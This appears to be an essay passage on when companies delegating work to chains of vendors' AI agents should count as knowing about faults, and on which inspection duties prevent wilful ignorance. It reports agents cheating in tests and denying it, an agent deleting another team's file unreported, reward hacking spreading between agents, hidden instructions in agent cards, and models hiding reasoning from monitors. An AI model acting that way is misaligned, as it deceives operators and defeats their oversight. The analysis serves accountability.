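**The model's working context** is the text the model processes during a task. The status report becomes part of it and may influence the next step, for instance if the operator has instructed the orchestrator to stop when a vendor keeps copies. After the task, the text is gone unless the operator has arranged to save it.

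One could compare the model to a clerk who reads the report, acts on it and forgets it. If the clerk's knowledge counts as the company's but the text in the model's context does not, a company can reduce what it legally knows by replacing clerks with software. However, a clerk who notices a problem can tell a manager, whereas a sentence in the context may not affect anything the model does. Outsiders can also add text to the context. Ghumare describes attacks in which an agent card contains hidden instructions to the model that reads it. If all text in the context counted as the company's knowledge, a competitor could give the travel company "knowledge" of anything by writing it in a card.

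A sensible middle position is to count the report as the operator's knowledge if the operator could, at reasonable cost, have had the software save it or alert somebody. The operator would then gain nothing by deleting the report quickly.

The visa vendor's staff chose the passport reader and may know that it keeps copies. American law generally attributes an agent's knowledge to the company it works for if the fact matters to the agent's work, but a vendor that sells the same service to everyone on its own terms is usually not an agent in the legal sense. Attributing none of the vendor's knowledge to the travel company would let the company profit from a contract that allows the vendor to keep quiet, like the supermarket whose auditor may not report on farms, but attributing all of it would make the company answer for facts it had no means of obtaining. It seems fair to hold the travel company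 responsible for what the vendor would have told it if asked.

### Data protection and the list of sub-processors

Data protection law already applies to the passport scan. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the travel company is the controller, because it decides why and how to use the customer's data. The visa vendor is its processor, and the company behind the passport reader is a sub-processor.

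The European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities cooperate, adopted *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* in 2024. Under the opinion, a controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times, even if the risk is low. The processor should supply these details without being asked and keep them up to date. This duty applies even without a warning, so the controller cannot excuse itself by saying that it never heard of the passport reader.

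The travel company, as controller, must also verify that every company in the chain offers sufficient guarantees. It may rely on what the visa vendor tells it and look further where the information seems incomplete or inaccurate, and it should check more closely when the risk is high. It does not have to routinely request the contracts between the vendors. The EDPB emphasised when it announced the opinion that the travel company still makes the final decision on whether to use the passport reader.

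Under this kind of rule, a business must always identify every company in its supply chain, but how thoroughly it must check them depends on the risk. A supermarket, for example, would need a list of its orange farms before deciding which ones to inspect.

An orchestrator that relies on A2A alone cannot produce such a list, because the agent card has no field for sub-agents. The travel company has to get the list by contract or from the optional records of calls. That is difficult if the visa agent picks a passport reader from a catalogue for each task, because the list may be out of date within hours.

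The duty also has a limit that a vendor can use. Linklaters, summarising the Spanish guidance, notes that a service falls outside data protection law if it supplies only non-personal data and cannot identify any user. If the visa agent read the passport itself and got from another service only a list of nationalities that need a transit visa, the travel company would not have to know who ran that service. This is good for privacy, because fewer parties receive the passport scan, but it does not help a customer who misses her flight because the list was out of date. Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the ICO expects it to be harder to tell controllers from processors when several vendors' agents work together.

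One part of the GDPR does depend on knowledge. Once a controller becomes aware of a data breach that puts people at risk, it must report the breach to the authority without undue delay. The EDPB's guidelines on breaches treat a controller as aware once its processor has informed it. If the company behind the passport reader loses the copies and tells nobody, the travel company's duty to report does not begin. The GDPR partly addresses this by requiring processors to tell controllers about breaches, but that duty also begins only when the processor becomes aware of the breach.

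### "Reason to consider" a risk under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a knowledge trigger for deployers, the companies that use AI systems in their work, but it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The travel company's visa check probably is not one, since the Act's entry on visa applications concerns systems used by public authorities or on their behalf. But suppose the company also has an orchestrator that sorts job applications, which does count as high-risk, and the orchestrator sends applicants' certificates to another vendor's agent for checking.

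Paragraph 5 of *Article 26*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires a deployer to monitor the system according to its instructions for use, whether or not anyone has warned the deployer. If the deployer has "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the supervisory authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. If it has identified a serious incident, it must report the incident immediately.

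"Reason to consider" does not require certainty, and together with the monitoring duty it avoids some of the circularity in the German rule on indirect suppliers. An authority can ask what proper monitoring would have revealed and treat that as a reason the deployer had. But the system's supplier writes the instructions, and if they do not mention other vendors' sub-agents, the deployer can argue that it had no duty to watch them. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only logs "under their control", which usually excludes the records of another vendor's agent.

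The duty to stop gives a company a reason not to look for faults. If the company finds that the certificate agent wrongly rejects foreign diplomas, it may have to return to reading applications by hand until somebody fixes the problem. A competitor that never compared the agent's answers with real diplomas can keep using the agent, although it risks a penalty for poor monitoring.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a separate law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. It came into force six days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as one that sorts job applications, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products.

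### Careless selection and supervision

In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a company can be liable for choosing or supervising its helpers carelessly. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, this includes negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so the program cannot legally be an agent. In the travel example, only a vendor could therefore be a legal agent, and only if the travel company has enough control over it. A related rule covers the careless choice of independent contractors, but it mainly concerns physical injuries, so a customer who loses only the price of her ticket would more likely rely on her contract with the travel company.

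These rules apply even if the company doesn't know of a problem, because courts ask what a reasonable company would have checked. But the customer can raise that question only after she has been harmed, and she has to show that a reasonable check would have prevented the harm. She could probably show this if the passport reader regularly got dates wrong. It would be much harder to show that the travel company should have discovered copies on a server two companies away, and she would first have to find out about them herself.

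### Where the comparison with suppliers fails

The travel company can check some things about a sub-agent far more cheaply than a supermarket can check a farm. It can send the visa agent 500 test passports whose details it knows, overnight and without warning. If the vendor charges ten cents per check, this costs €50, compared with €20,000 for the inspection of the orange farm. If the passport reader gets one expiry date in a hundred wrong, the test has a 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup> chance of revealing at least one error, or more than 99 per cent. Courts ask what a reasonable company would have done, so the travel company would find it hard to justify skipping such a cheap check.

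But a test shows only what the passport reader returns, so no number of test passports will reveal whether the company behind it keeps copies. To find out, the travel company needs an auditor with access to the servers, who may well cost as much as the inspector on the farm. Otherwise, it has to trust a contract.

Cheap tests also don't remove the cost of having to act, which made up most of the incentive not to look in the orange example. Replacing a bad visa agent may be easy if several vendors offer visa agents through the same protocol. But if the travel company finds out that 40,000 passport scans are already on an insecure server, it may have to investigate, report a breach and write to 40,000 customers. That bill is likely to be larger the longer the company has gone without looking.

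An orchestrator's records can be more complete than a farm inspector's notes, because software can save every message the orchestrator sends and receives, while an inspector records only what he happens to see. But the orchestrator's records are complete only up to the vendor's boundary. Ghumare points out that developers give each layer of such a chain its own monitoring, so nobody automatically has a record of the whole. The software kits for A2A also store tasks in temporary memory by default, so a vendor that leaves the setting unchanged loses those records whenever the program restarts.

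A vendor can replace its model or its passport reader between two tasks, whereas a farm's sleeping quarters change little from week to week. The agent card has a version field, but the definitions do not specify which changes require a new number. A signed card remains valid even if everything behind it has changed. If a vendor makes a significant change once a month on average, at random times, the chance that a test result still describes the same system is about 79 per cent after a week and about one in 160,000 after a year. The CSDDD's five-year interval between assessments would be far too long for such a chain.

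For a knowledge trigger, the most important difference is that the operator decides what it records. A supermarket cannot stop a newspaper from writing about a farm, but few journalists or trade unions watch what happens between two vendors' agents, and the travel company controls most of the remaining evidence. It can choose not to request earlier messages or the optional records of calls, and it can discard the status reports. Each of these choices takes a line in a settings file, and the company then has no record of the sentence about retained copies.

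Companies have legitimate reasons to keep few records. Storing passport scans in logs puts customers at risk, and under data protection law, companies must not keep personal data longer than necessary. A company can address both concerns by recording who received a scan, when, and what the vendor reported about it, without saving the scan itself.

Turning off status reports can also leave better evidence of deliberate avoidance than not inspecting a farm does. Software teams usually record who changed a setting and when, so a court could see that an engineer turned off the reports the day after a customer asked who had her passport. Under the American test for willful blindness, that would look like a deliberate action to avoid the truth. If the software came with the reports turned off, there would be no such evidence.

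## Which duty to inspect sub-agents avoids the same incentive

If the travel company has to repair only the faults it knows about, it has little reason to keep the visa agent's status reports. The economic argument about the orange farm then applies to every task it delegates. The sums per task are tiny, but an orchestrator may delegate 100,000 tasks a year.

Suppose the visa agent mishandles one task in 25 (p = 0.04), for instance by sending the passport scan to a reader that keeps an unprotected copy. Checking the records of one task costs the travel company €0.10, which pays for software and for an employee's time on doubtful cases. Repairing a fault, in this case by getting the copy deleted, costs €5. If the company checks nothing, a complaint or a message from the vendor still has a one in ten chance (q = 0.1) of revealing a fault in time to repair it. A fault that nobody repairs costs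 the traveller €200 on average.

An operator that checks every task pays €0.10 + 0.04 × €5, or €0.30 per task. An operator that checks none pays 0.04 × 0.1 × €5, or €0.02. Not checking saves the operator €0.28 per task, or €28,000 a year, and increases the expected harm to travellers by €7.20 per task, or €720,000 a year. Checking prevents about €26 of harm for every euro it costs the operator, compared with €4 for inspecting the orange farm.

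### A duty to act on warnings

Suppose first that an operator must repair any fault it learns of but has no duty to look for faults. It then spends least by checking nothing. It can also make warnings rarer by changing its settings and hiding the complaints form. If this lowers q from 0.1 to 0.02, its cost per task falls from €0.02 to €0.004. That saves only €1,600 a year, so few managers would plan this, but an engineer trying to save storage space may do it unintentionally.

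The choice of vendor matters more. Suppose two vendors' visa agents make equally many mistakes, but one vendor reports every mistake to its customers (q = 1). Those customers pay €0.20 per task for repairs, while customers of the other vendor, which reports none, pay €0.02. The vendor that reports its mistakes would have to charge €0.18 less per task to compete.

An operator also has little reason to pay for quality. A visa agent that mishandled 0.8 per cent of tasks would reduce the expected harm to travellers by €5.76 per task, but an operator that never checks would save only 1.6 cents.

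### A duty to notice what a careful operator would notice

Under a "should have noticed" rule, an authority can fine the operator for a fault that a careful operator would have found. If 5 per cent of such faults lead to a fine, the fine must exceed €140 per task to make checking worthwhile (€0.28 ÷ (0.04 × 0.05)). That is less than the harm to the traveller, so it does not seem excessive.

The operator can respond by changing vendors instead of checking. With a fine of €200, not checking costs it €0.42 per task, so it would rather pay €0.30 to check. But suppose it moves to a vendor whose contract discloses nothing, and the chance of a fine falls to 1 per cent because hardly anybody can show what a careful operator would have seen. Not checking then costs only €0.10, so the operator has no reason to check. The rule prevents this switch only if the authority treats choosing such a vendor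 as careless in itself.

The rule works well for faults that customers notice. If the passport reader gets dates wrong, airlines will turn away many travellers, and some will complain. It works less well for copies on a server, because all 4,000 of a year's faults may stay hidden until somebody breaks into the server.

### A duty to inspect in proportion to risk

A duty to inspect sub-agents could instead apply even when no one has warned the operator. Before delegating, the operator would test the agent, find out which companies will handle the task, and secure the right to see relevant records. During the delegation, it would check a share of the tasks, and that share would be larger when the likely harm is greater or harder to undo, or when the operator knows less about the vendor.

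A fine for not inspecting, like a fine for a missing risk map, applies whether or not there is a fault. With the same 5 per cent chance, it only has to exceed €5.60 per task, one twenty-fifth of the fine for an overlooked fault.

But no authority will examine 100,000 tasks one by one. If it fines an operator at most once a year, again with a probability of 5 per cent, the fine has to exceed €560,000 under either rule, because 100,000 tasks are practically certain to include some faults. The inspection duty then no longer has the advantage of a smaller fine. As with the risk map, however, the authority can raise this probability by asking more operators for their records.

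A silent vendor is no use to an operator with this duty, because the operator could not show that it had inspected anything. Vendors that provide good records become more valuable, and so do reliable ones. An operator that checks every task pays €0.30 per task with the original visa agent and €0.14 with the one that fails in 0.8 per cent of tasks, so it would pay up to €0.16 more per task for the better agent.

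The operator's cheapest remaining response is a worthless check. A program that approves everything for one cent would bring the operator's cost to €0.03 per task. An authority can expose such a program by slipping 100 tasks with known faults into the operator's records and counting how many the check finds, which is easier than exposing a careless farm inspector.

Proportionality also limits the duty to inspect. If a fault costs somebody €200, checking every task is worth the total cost when at least one task in about 1,750 goes wrong. If a fault costs only €10, as when an agent recommends a restaurant that has closed, checking every task is worth it only when at least one in about 45 goes wrong. An operator could reasonably check every passport but only a small sample of restaurant tips.

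### How often agents cheat in tests

Whether an operator needs to check one task in a hundred or all of them depends partly on p, which varies a great deal between models. The security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its tests in December 2026. For one test, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one scenario in which an agent had to free space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

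The table shows what would happen if each model's cheating rate were the chance of a harmful fault in a visa check and all other figures stayed the same.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Operator saves per task by not checking | Harm prevented by checking | Lowest effective fine for not inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | €0.14 | €1.44 | €2.72 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | €0.15 | €1.98 | €2.99 |
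| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | €0.46 | €14.40 | €9.20 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | €0.94 | €33.48 | €18.74 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | €2.93 | €113.04 | €58.52 |

An operator saves the most by not checking the worst model, because that model would cause the most repairs. A flat fine of €5.60 per task would make operators check the two most reliable models but not the other three. The fine should therefore rise with the risk, or be high enough to make operators check even the worst agents they use.

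The rates come from test scenarios, so they do not measure how often real tasks go wrong. Not every instance of cheating harms an outsider, and a visa check may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than a programming task. An honest agent can also misread a passport. The test still gives an operator a reason to ask which model a vendor uses. Asking takes little effort, and the A2A protocol does not disclose the model.

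Other tests produce different rates. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran cyber security tests in which models had to find a hidden piece of text without breaking set rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 9.1 per cent for Claude 4.7 Opus, over 475 runs each. Most models denied wrongdoing when the testers asked. An operator therefore learns little by asking a sub-agent whether it followed the rules, just as a supermarket learns little from a packing house's questionnaire.

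Agents also misbehave outside tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 unverified reports from users. A language model rated 79 per cent of them negligible or minor and 3.4 per cent severe. If that distribution is roughly right, it is a reason to check tasks in proportion to their risk rather than all equally.

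### Instructions that leave the method open

An operator influences p through the instructions it gives. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants saw a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the number themselves, and about 75 per cent were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to report it. When they only set a goal for the machine, on a scale between accuracy and profit, between 12 and 16 per cent were honest.

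People who set the goal never had to order a lie. Like the dictators who did not click to learn what the other person would receive, they could take the money without facing exactly what they were doing. The effect was the same whether they chose to delegate or had to. Similarly, a manager who tells an orchestrator to settle visa questions as cheaply as possible has not told it to use a careless passport reader.

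The experiments used small sums and had people instruct a machine directly, so they do not show how an orchestrator instructs its sub-agents. But they are a good reason for an authority to read an operator's instructions as well as its inspection records. Instructions are short, and an operator can keep them without keeping any passport scans.

Good instructions reduce cheating but do not replace checks. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 runs audited. The models cheated in 33 per cent of runs with no warning against cheating, and in 8.5 per cent with the harshest warning, which listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under a warning than without one. With warnings, the models also searched the web for solutions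 less often and probed the test's infrastructure more. If an operator forbids only the shortcuts it has already seen, models may therefore find others.

In the runs without a warning, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly. Without the audit, an operator that looked only at finished results would have accepted the cheating as good work.

Testing a sub-agent once, before the first task, also misses what it picks up from other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated too, and 34 per cent did so when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. On a new problem, 70 per cent cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared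 with 32 per cent after seeing an empty record.

The travel company's agents probably share less than Vaid's did. But if they share a record, the company should remove a faulty result before other agents see it, not just reject it. The model's assumption that a repair costs €5 whenever it happens is then too optimistic, because a fault left in the record for a week can lead to many more faults.

### Proposals for checking along a chain

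In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind expect that agents in competitive markets may skip expensive safety checks to be faster or cheaper than their rivals. They therefore want "safety floors", which are mandatory checks for certain kinds of task, such as financial transactions and the handling of health data. This duty to inspect would apply even without a warning.

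In their design, an orchestrator should split a task until each part has a result that somebody can check, and only then delegate. Reading an expiry date meets this condition because a second reader can confirm the date, but keeping no copy of the scan does not.

For longer chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose signed reports. The visa agent checks the passport reader, signs a summary of its findings, and sends it to the orchestrator with its own result. The orchestrator checks only whether the visa agent checks properly, not the passport reader itself. A third party can certify the visa vendor's checking procedure. Without the certificate, the travel company would depend on a vendor that gains by reporting no faults, just as a supermarket that collects written assurances depends on its packing house.

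They also describe a "liability firebreak". At set points in a chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down, or stop and ask a human for new authority. In practice, the agent's operator would accept the liability. If the visa vendor does so and faces the same costs as the travel company in the model, checking is cheaper than not checking once about one in 26 of the hidden faults leads to a successful claim of €200. The orange farm would have needed one in four. But hardly anyone sues over €200, or over a copy they don't know exists. The firebreak would work much better with collective claims or automatic refunds.

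The paper sets out a framework and reports no experiment that tests it, so nobody knows yet whether vendors would accept such terms.

MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the first version of the country's guidance for companies in January, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a revision in May after comments from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to assess an agent's risks before using it. It lists a vendor's providing or operating the agent among the factors that make harm more likely, and tells organisations to consider how far this limits their visibility and control. This advice counts a vendor that discloses nothing as a risk, whereas such a vendor benefits an operator whose only duty is to act on warnings.

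One of the framework's examples shows what proportionate oversight can look like. The software company Dayos uses an agent to answer its staff's IT requests. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

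By these criteria, a visa check would not belong in the same group as the password resets, because no one can reliably get back a passport scan once it has been copied, even though a wrong answer can be corrected before the flight.

The framework imposes no fines, so it does not change the financial incentives of an operator that only wants to save money. Legislators or courts could use it as evidence of what a careful operator does, as they did with the UN and OECD texts for supply chains.

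### A contract that forbids access to the records

Suppose the visa vendor offers a good price, but its contract denies customers access to its traces, the records of what the agent did at each step. Under a duty to act on warnings, the travel company could lawfully sign this contract and save money. Under a "should have noticed" rule, it could argue that it had no way to notice anything. A supermarket that barred its auditor from the farms faced a similar question.

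The outcome of an inspection duty should depend on the stakes. The company can sign with a vendor for restaurant tips and test the answers, but for passport scans it needs some other evidence of what happens to them, such as an independent auditor's certificate, and should choose another vendor if it cannot get any. According to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*, the January version of the Singapore framework similarly advises organisations to consider alternatives if an outside product lacks features such as detailed logs of tool use.

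The travel company chose the clause, so it should not be able to use it as an excuse. But a travel agency with five employees could not negotiate the clause if every vendor imposed it. A legislator would then do better to ban the clause, or to put the duty to inspect on the vendors, than to fine the agency.

### A sub-agent that delegates onward without notice

Three weeks after the travel company checks the visa agent and its passport reader, the visa vendor switches to a cheaper reader without telling anyone. The company should not be held responsible for the first few days after the switch if its contract required notice and its checks were frequent enough for passport data. If its last check had been eleven months earlier, it should be responsible, because it knew vendors can change readers overnight.

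Some proposals would make such a switch harder. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a digital credential that ties an agent to the human responsible for it. The human signs a token that names the agent, what it may do and for how long, and can revoke the token before it expires. The new passport reader would have no token from the travel company, so it could not open the company's systems.

But the visa agent already has the scan and can send it to anyone, with or without a token. Credentials control access to a system and do not stop an agent from passing on what it has received. The travel company can protect travellers better by sending less data. Tomašev and colleagues recommend giving each sub-agent only the permissions its part of the task requires. If the orchestrator's own software read the passport and sent the visa agent only the nationality and expiry date, nobody further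 down would have a scan to keep.

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) proposes a mathematical method for dividing responsibility for an error among the agents in a chain. Such a method needs a record of which agents took part, so it cannot replace the duty to find that out.

### A check that nobody reads

The travel company might also have a program check every task record. Over three months the program marks 300 records with the words "copy retained", and no employee opens the list of marked records. Under a duty to act on warnings, the company is worse off than a competitor without the program, because the list may count as the company's knowledge. Its lawyer might well advise it to remove the program.

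An inspection duty treats the two companies alike because neither has inspected anything. A check should count only if a person, or software with the power to stop the delegation, acts on its results. The company that ran the program then has no reason to remove it, and to comply it only needs to assign an employee to read the list.

Employees may also open the list and approve everything on it. IMDA recommends auditing human oversight regularly, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the May revision suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take. If about 4 per cent of tasks go wrong and a reviewer who sees all of them objects to one in a thousand, he is missing nearly all the errors. If he spends three seconds on each record, he is probably not reading them. But a reviewer may also object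 rarely because the agent is good, so it is worth adding some known faults to see whether he finds them.

### Cost, trade secrets, privacy and false alarms

In the model, checking all 100,000 tasks costs €10,000 a year and repairs cost another €20,000. These figures exclude the cost of examining the vendor before the first task. If an independent audit costs €5,000, it adds 5 cents to each task for this operator, but €5 to each task for an agency that delegates only 1,000 a year. Small operators would need shared certificates, and the vendor could pay for one audit and show the result to all its customers. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety could otherwise become a luxury, and want a minimum level of reliability for every user.

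An operator can also begin with a sample. Checking one task in ten costs €0.048 per task on average and prevents only €0.72 of harm directly. But 10,000 checks will find about 400 faults if p is 0.04, which is more than enough to show that the operator should look for a better vendor.

Vendors object that inspections expose trade secrets. A visa vendor may reasonably refuse to show a customer its instructions to the model or the price it pays its passport reader, but it can give an auditor access instead. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let a vendor prove that it carried out a computation correctly without showing the data, though they concede that these take time and computing power. Such a proof would also not show whether anyone kept a copy of the scan. Their proposal to run sensitive tasks in a sealed computing environment is more useful for that, because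 the travel company can verify which program runs there before it sends the scan.

Inspection can itself harm privacy. IMDA warns that agents that share memory and intermediate results are more likely to log sensitive data by accident. An inspector who needs full traces would create another store of passport data. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted service could read the raw records and pass on only anonymous or pseudonymous confirmation.

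False alarms are the most practical of these problems. Suppose the checking software finds 90 per cent of faults and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the tasks that went well. Of 100,000 tasks, it flags 3,600 that are faulty and 4,800 that are not, so 57 per cent of the alarms are false. If the sub-agent gets only 0.8 per cent of tasks wrong, 87 per cent of the alarms are false. An employee who costs €30 an hour and spends two minutes on each alarm can check all 8,400 for €8,400, which is within the model's budget of €10,000. But people who see mostly false alarms tend to stop taking them seriously. Tomašev and colleagues call for a system that lets routine tasks through and requires closer checks where the stakes or the uncertainty are higher. The operator could also have a second program recheck the flagged tasks and have the employee check only those that both programs flag, although this would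 miss more faults.

### Models that are harder to monitor

Many checks rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This evidence is becoming less reliable. The AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that make models easy to monitor in its pre-release tests. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they can better control what their written reasoning shows when told to.

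OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better basic training improves a model's ability to reason without writing, and that some later training can make it better at controlling what it writes. They call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but conclude that the trend will continue and models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

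A travel company that uses A2A does not see the visa agent's reasoning anyway. The loss affects the vendor first, because the vendor becomes less sure of what its own model did. This makes the signed reports that Tomašev and colleagues propose less valuable, even if every vendor in the chain is honest.

Checks can be worthwhile even when they miss most faults. In the model, a check that finds only one fault in ten costs the operator about €0.12 more per task than no check but prevents €0.72 of harm. With €200 at stake, the check is worth its cost unless it finds fewer than about one fault in 70. The greater danger is that an operator sees a clean record, believes nothing went wrong, and gives the sub-agent more to do.

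As models become harder to monitor, a "should have noticed" rule weakens more than an inspection duty does. A careful operator notices less and so has to answer for less. Operators would even benefit from choosing the models that are hardest to monitor. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that progress in AI capabilities must not come at the expense of our ability to scrutinise the systems. Under an inspection duty proportional to risk, an operator would have to count poor monitorability against a sub-agent, just as it counts a contract that forbids access to the records.

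The operator can then rely more on measures that work without insight into the model. It can send less data, use sealed environments, compare the results of two independent agents, and require human approval through the software. IMDA recommends the last measure because a model may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. If these measures are not enough and the harm would be irreversible, the operator should keep the task away from the agent, as Dayos does with security changes.
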